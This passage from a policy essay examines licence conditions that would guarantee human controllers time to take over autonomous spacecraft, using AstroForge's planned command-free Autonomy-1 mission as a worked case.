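Three kinds of proposal would move licensing towards such a condition, though none includes a takeover time.

The 2024 report of the International Institute of Space Law's working group on AI, which Tuana Yazici chaired, proposes adding AI guidelines to the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities and adopting a UN resolution on AI governance in space. It also draws possible models from air and maritime law, including the article of the Chicago Convention under which states cooperate on common aviation standards. The institute's president calls the report a contribution to the discussion, not the institute's formal position. The code of conduct is a weak place to start because states discussed a draft for years and never adopted it. A UN resolution would be easier to get, but states would still have to turn it into licence conditions.

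Legal scholars have focused more on what machines may decide. Ormsbee, for example, wants the law to recognise consultations between two satellites' software before a manoeuvre. An evidence file could list the machines' agreement as a decision left to them, and the log could record what each side proposed.

Eurasia Review's proposal that permissions be declared before launch is the most practical of the three, because space agencies and licensing authorities could adopt it without a new treaty, and each country and company could keep its own control software. The article adds that future landers and rovers will share services such as Moonlight, ESA's planned lunar communications and navigation network, which gives operators a reason to care what other operators' machines are permitted to do autonomously.

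In the United States, the Commerce Department's programme for missions that no agency clearly regulates is a natural place to test a handover requirement. *The GT Space Report* (2026), a review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the programme a pilot. It says the practical value of the programme and of the FCC's new licensing rules will depend partly on whether operators can support what they tell the government. Certification under the programme is voluntary, so a few companies could prepare evidence files and find out what they cost before anyone makes them compulsory. Regulators have little interest in requiring more at the moment, since the FCC has just moved towards letting applicants certify their own compliance.

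### Would the requirement do more harm than good?

A badly designed requirement would make some missions more dangerous by giving control to a person who performs worse than the machine. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, expects human operators to find growing constellations increasingly difficult to run and AI to be able to help soon. A declared-time rule can allow for cases where the machine does better alone by accepting "no handover" from applicants who demonstrate this. The agency can test the claim by mixing false alarms into the rehearsals. Operators would fail a run if they took over from a machine that was working properly or ignored a real fault.

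Distance also makes many handovers impossible, whatever the licence requires. As described earlier, Eurasia Review proposes setting the machine's limits in advance. For a landing on Mars, the evidence file would record those limits and the last point at which controllers can still postpone the descent. The licence should still include the handovers that remain possible, such as recovering a parked rover.

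The cost of rehearsals is a more serious problem, because companies may move to a country that asks for less. If each rehearsal takes four people three hours, 59 rehearsals take 708 working hours, or about 18 weeks for one person, and 299 take about 90 weeks. A large operator would hardly notice, but 90 weeks of work could easily end a university project. An agency can exempt satellites that have no thrusters and fall out of orbit within a few years, since a failed takeover would rarely harm anyone else.

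Larger companies will still compare countries. Carmakers have less reason to do so because the countries that apply Regulation No. 157 recognise each other's approvals. Space has no such system, but a country can require an equivalent evidence file from operators that want to serve its customers, and the proposed EU Space Act would apply to foreign operators in a similar way. The launching state's liability is also a deterrent, though a weak one for damage in orbit.

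A company might also appoint a controller who has no real chance of taking over, then blame that person after an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), because the person takes the impact in place of the company and its technology. Energia's account of the Mir collision comes close to this, since it focused on the commander, who had no measurements of speed. Requiring only that a human be in charge would make the problem worse. Under a declared-time rule, the company has to show that its ordinary controllers succeed with the staffing and displays they will have in operation. If they can't, the licence should record that the machine is in control and that the company answers for it. The logs can then show whether a controller who failed had as much time as the company had promised.

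### A mission that plans to take no commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, is planning a mission that would test all three forms of the condition. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, quotes the 22 September announcement by the company's chief executive, Matt Gialich. Autonomy-1 is to launch into Earth orbit in early 2027, on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. After Autonomy-1 separates from the rocket, the company does "not intend to send the spacecraft a single command". An AI model named Solo will coordinate the spacecraft's functions on top of conventional flight software, and it also has to support a NASA instrument on board.

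AstroForge presents this as the first mission to run without any commands after separation. Sputnik 1 also took no commands in 1957, but its operation required no decisions. The company wants to operate many probes at once, which would be exhausting and expensive to do by hand.

Gialich writes that information will flow only from the spacecraft to the ground. That could describe a spacecraft with a receiver that nobody plans to use, or one without any receiver. The difference matters a great deal for a licence:

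| Form of the condition | With a working receiver | Without a receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time of 24 hours | Passes if every fault leaves 24 hours and controllers are standing by | Fails, because no amount of time makes a takeover possible |
| Declared time | Passes if rehearsals show that controllers can stop the spacecraft in time | Passes only if AstroForge proves that each function is safe without a handover |
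| Safety outcome | Passes if the calculated risk is below the limit | The same test, but the calculation can't count on people to stop a fault |

The fixed time is clear but doesn't account for how much harm the spacecraft could do. If Autonomy-1 has no thrusters and flies low enough to burn up within a few years, a wrong decision by Solo would mostly damage AstroForge's own mission. A ban would then prevent a useful experiment for little benefit.

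Thrusters would change this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the spacecraft has a mass of 100 kilograms and an electric thruster with a force of 0.01 newtons. If Solo wrongly fires it without a break in the direction of flight, the spacecraft gains 8.6 metres per second a day. From an altitude of 400 kilometres it would climb by

2 × 6,771 × 8.6 / 7,670 ≈ 15 kilometres a day

where 6,771 is the distance from the Earth's centre in kilometres and 7,670 the orbital speed in metres per second. It would reach the 480 kilometres to which SpaceX is lowering thousands of Starlink satellites in a little over five days. Without a receiver, controllers could follow the climb through telemetry and warn other operators, but they couldn't stop it. With one, the 26 hours of the earlier example would leave plenty of time.

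The declared-time rule suits this case best, because AstroForge would have to explain how it limits the harm if nobody can intervene. For example, it could fit a timer that permanently disables the thruster, or carry too little fuel to reach busier orbits. The same design might pass an outcome rule, but the company could then rely on an estimate of how often Solo fails, which would be based on few data. Solo's first flight is to be on AstroForge's DeepSpace-2 mission, which was due to launch in late 2026, and where it will make decisions but have no authority to carry them out. AstroForge's two earlier missions also offer little reassurance. Its first satellite could not activate its refining equipment, and the company lost its second in 2025 after trouble establishing communications.

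Even a perfect flight of Autonomy-1 would prove little about Solo's reliability. By the formula used for the rehearsals, one success in one attempt shows with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is at least 5 percent.

AstroForge could avoid much of the difficulty by fitting a receiver that accepts a single authenticated command to stop thrusting and enter safe mode. SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions* describes a different AstroForge spacecraft that can operate for more than a week without ground contact and still accept software updates by radio. The company evidently knows how to combine independence with a command link. If nothing went wrong, controllers would never send the command, so the mission would still fly without one.
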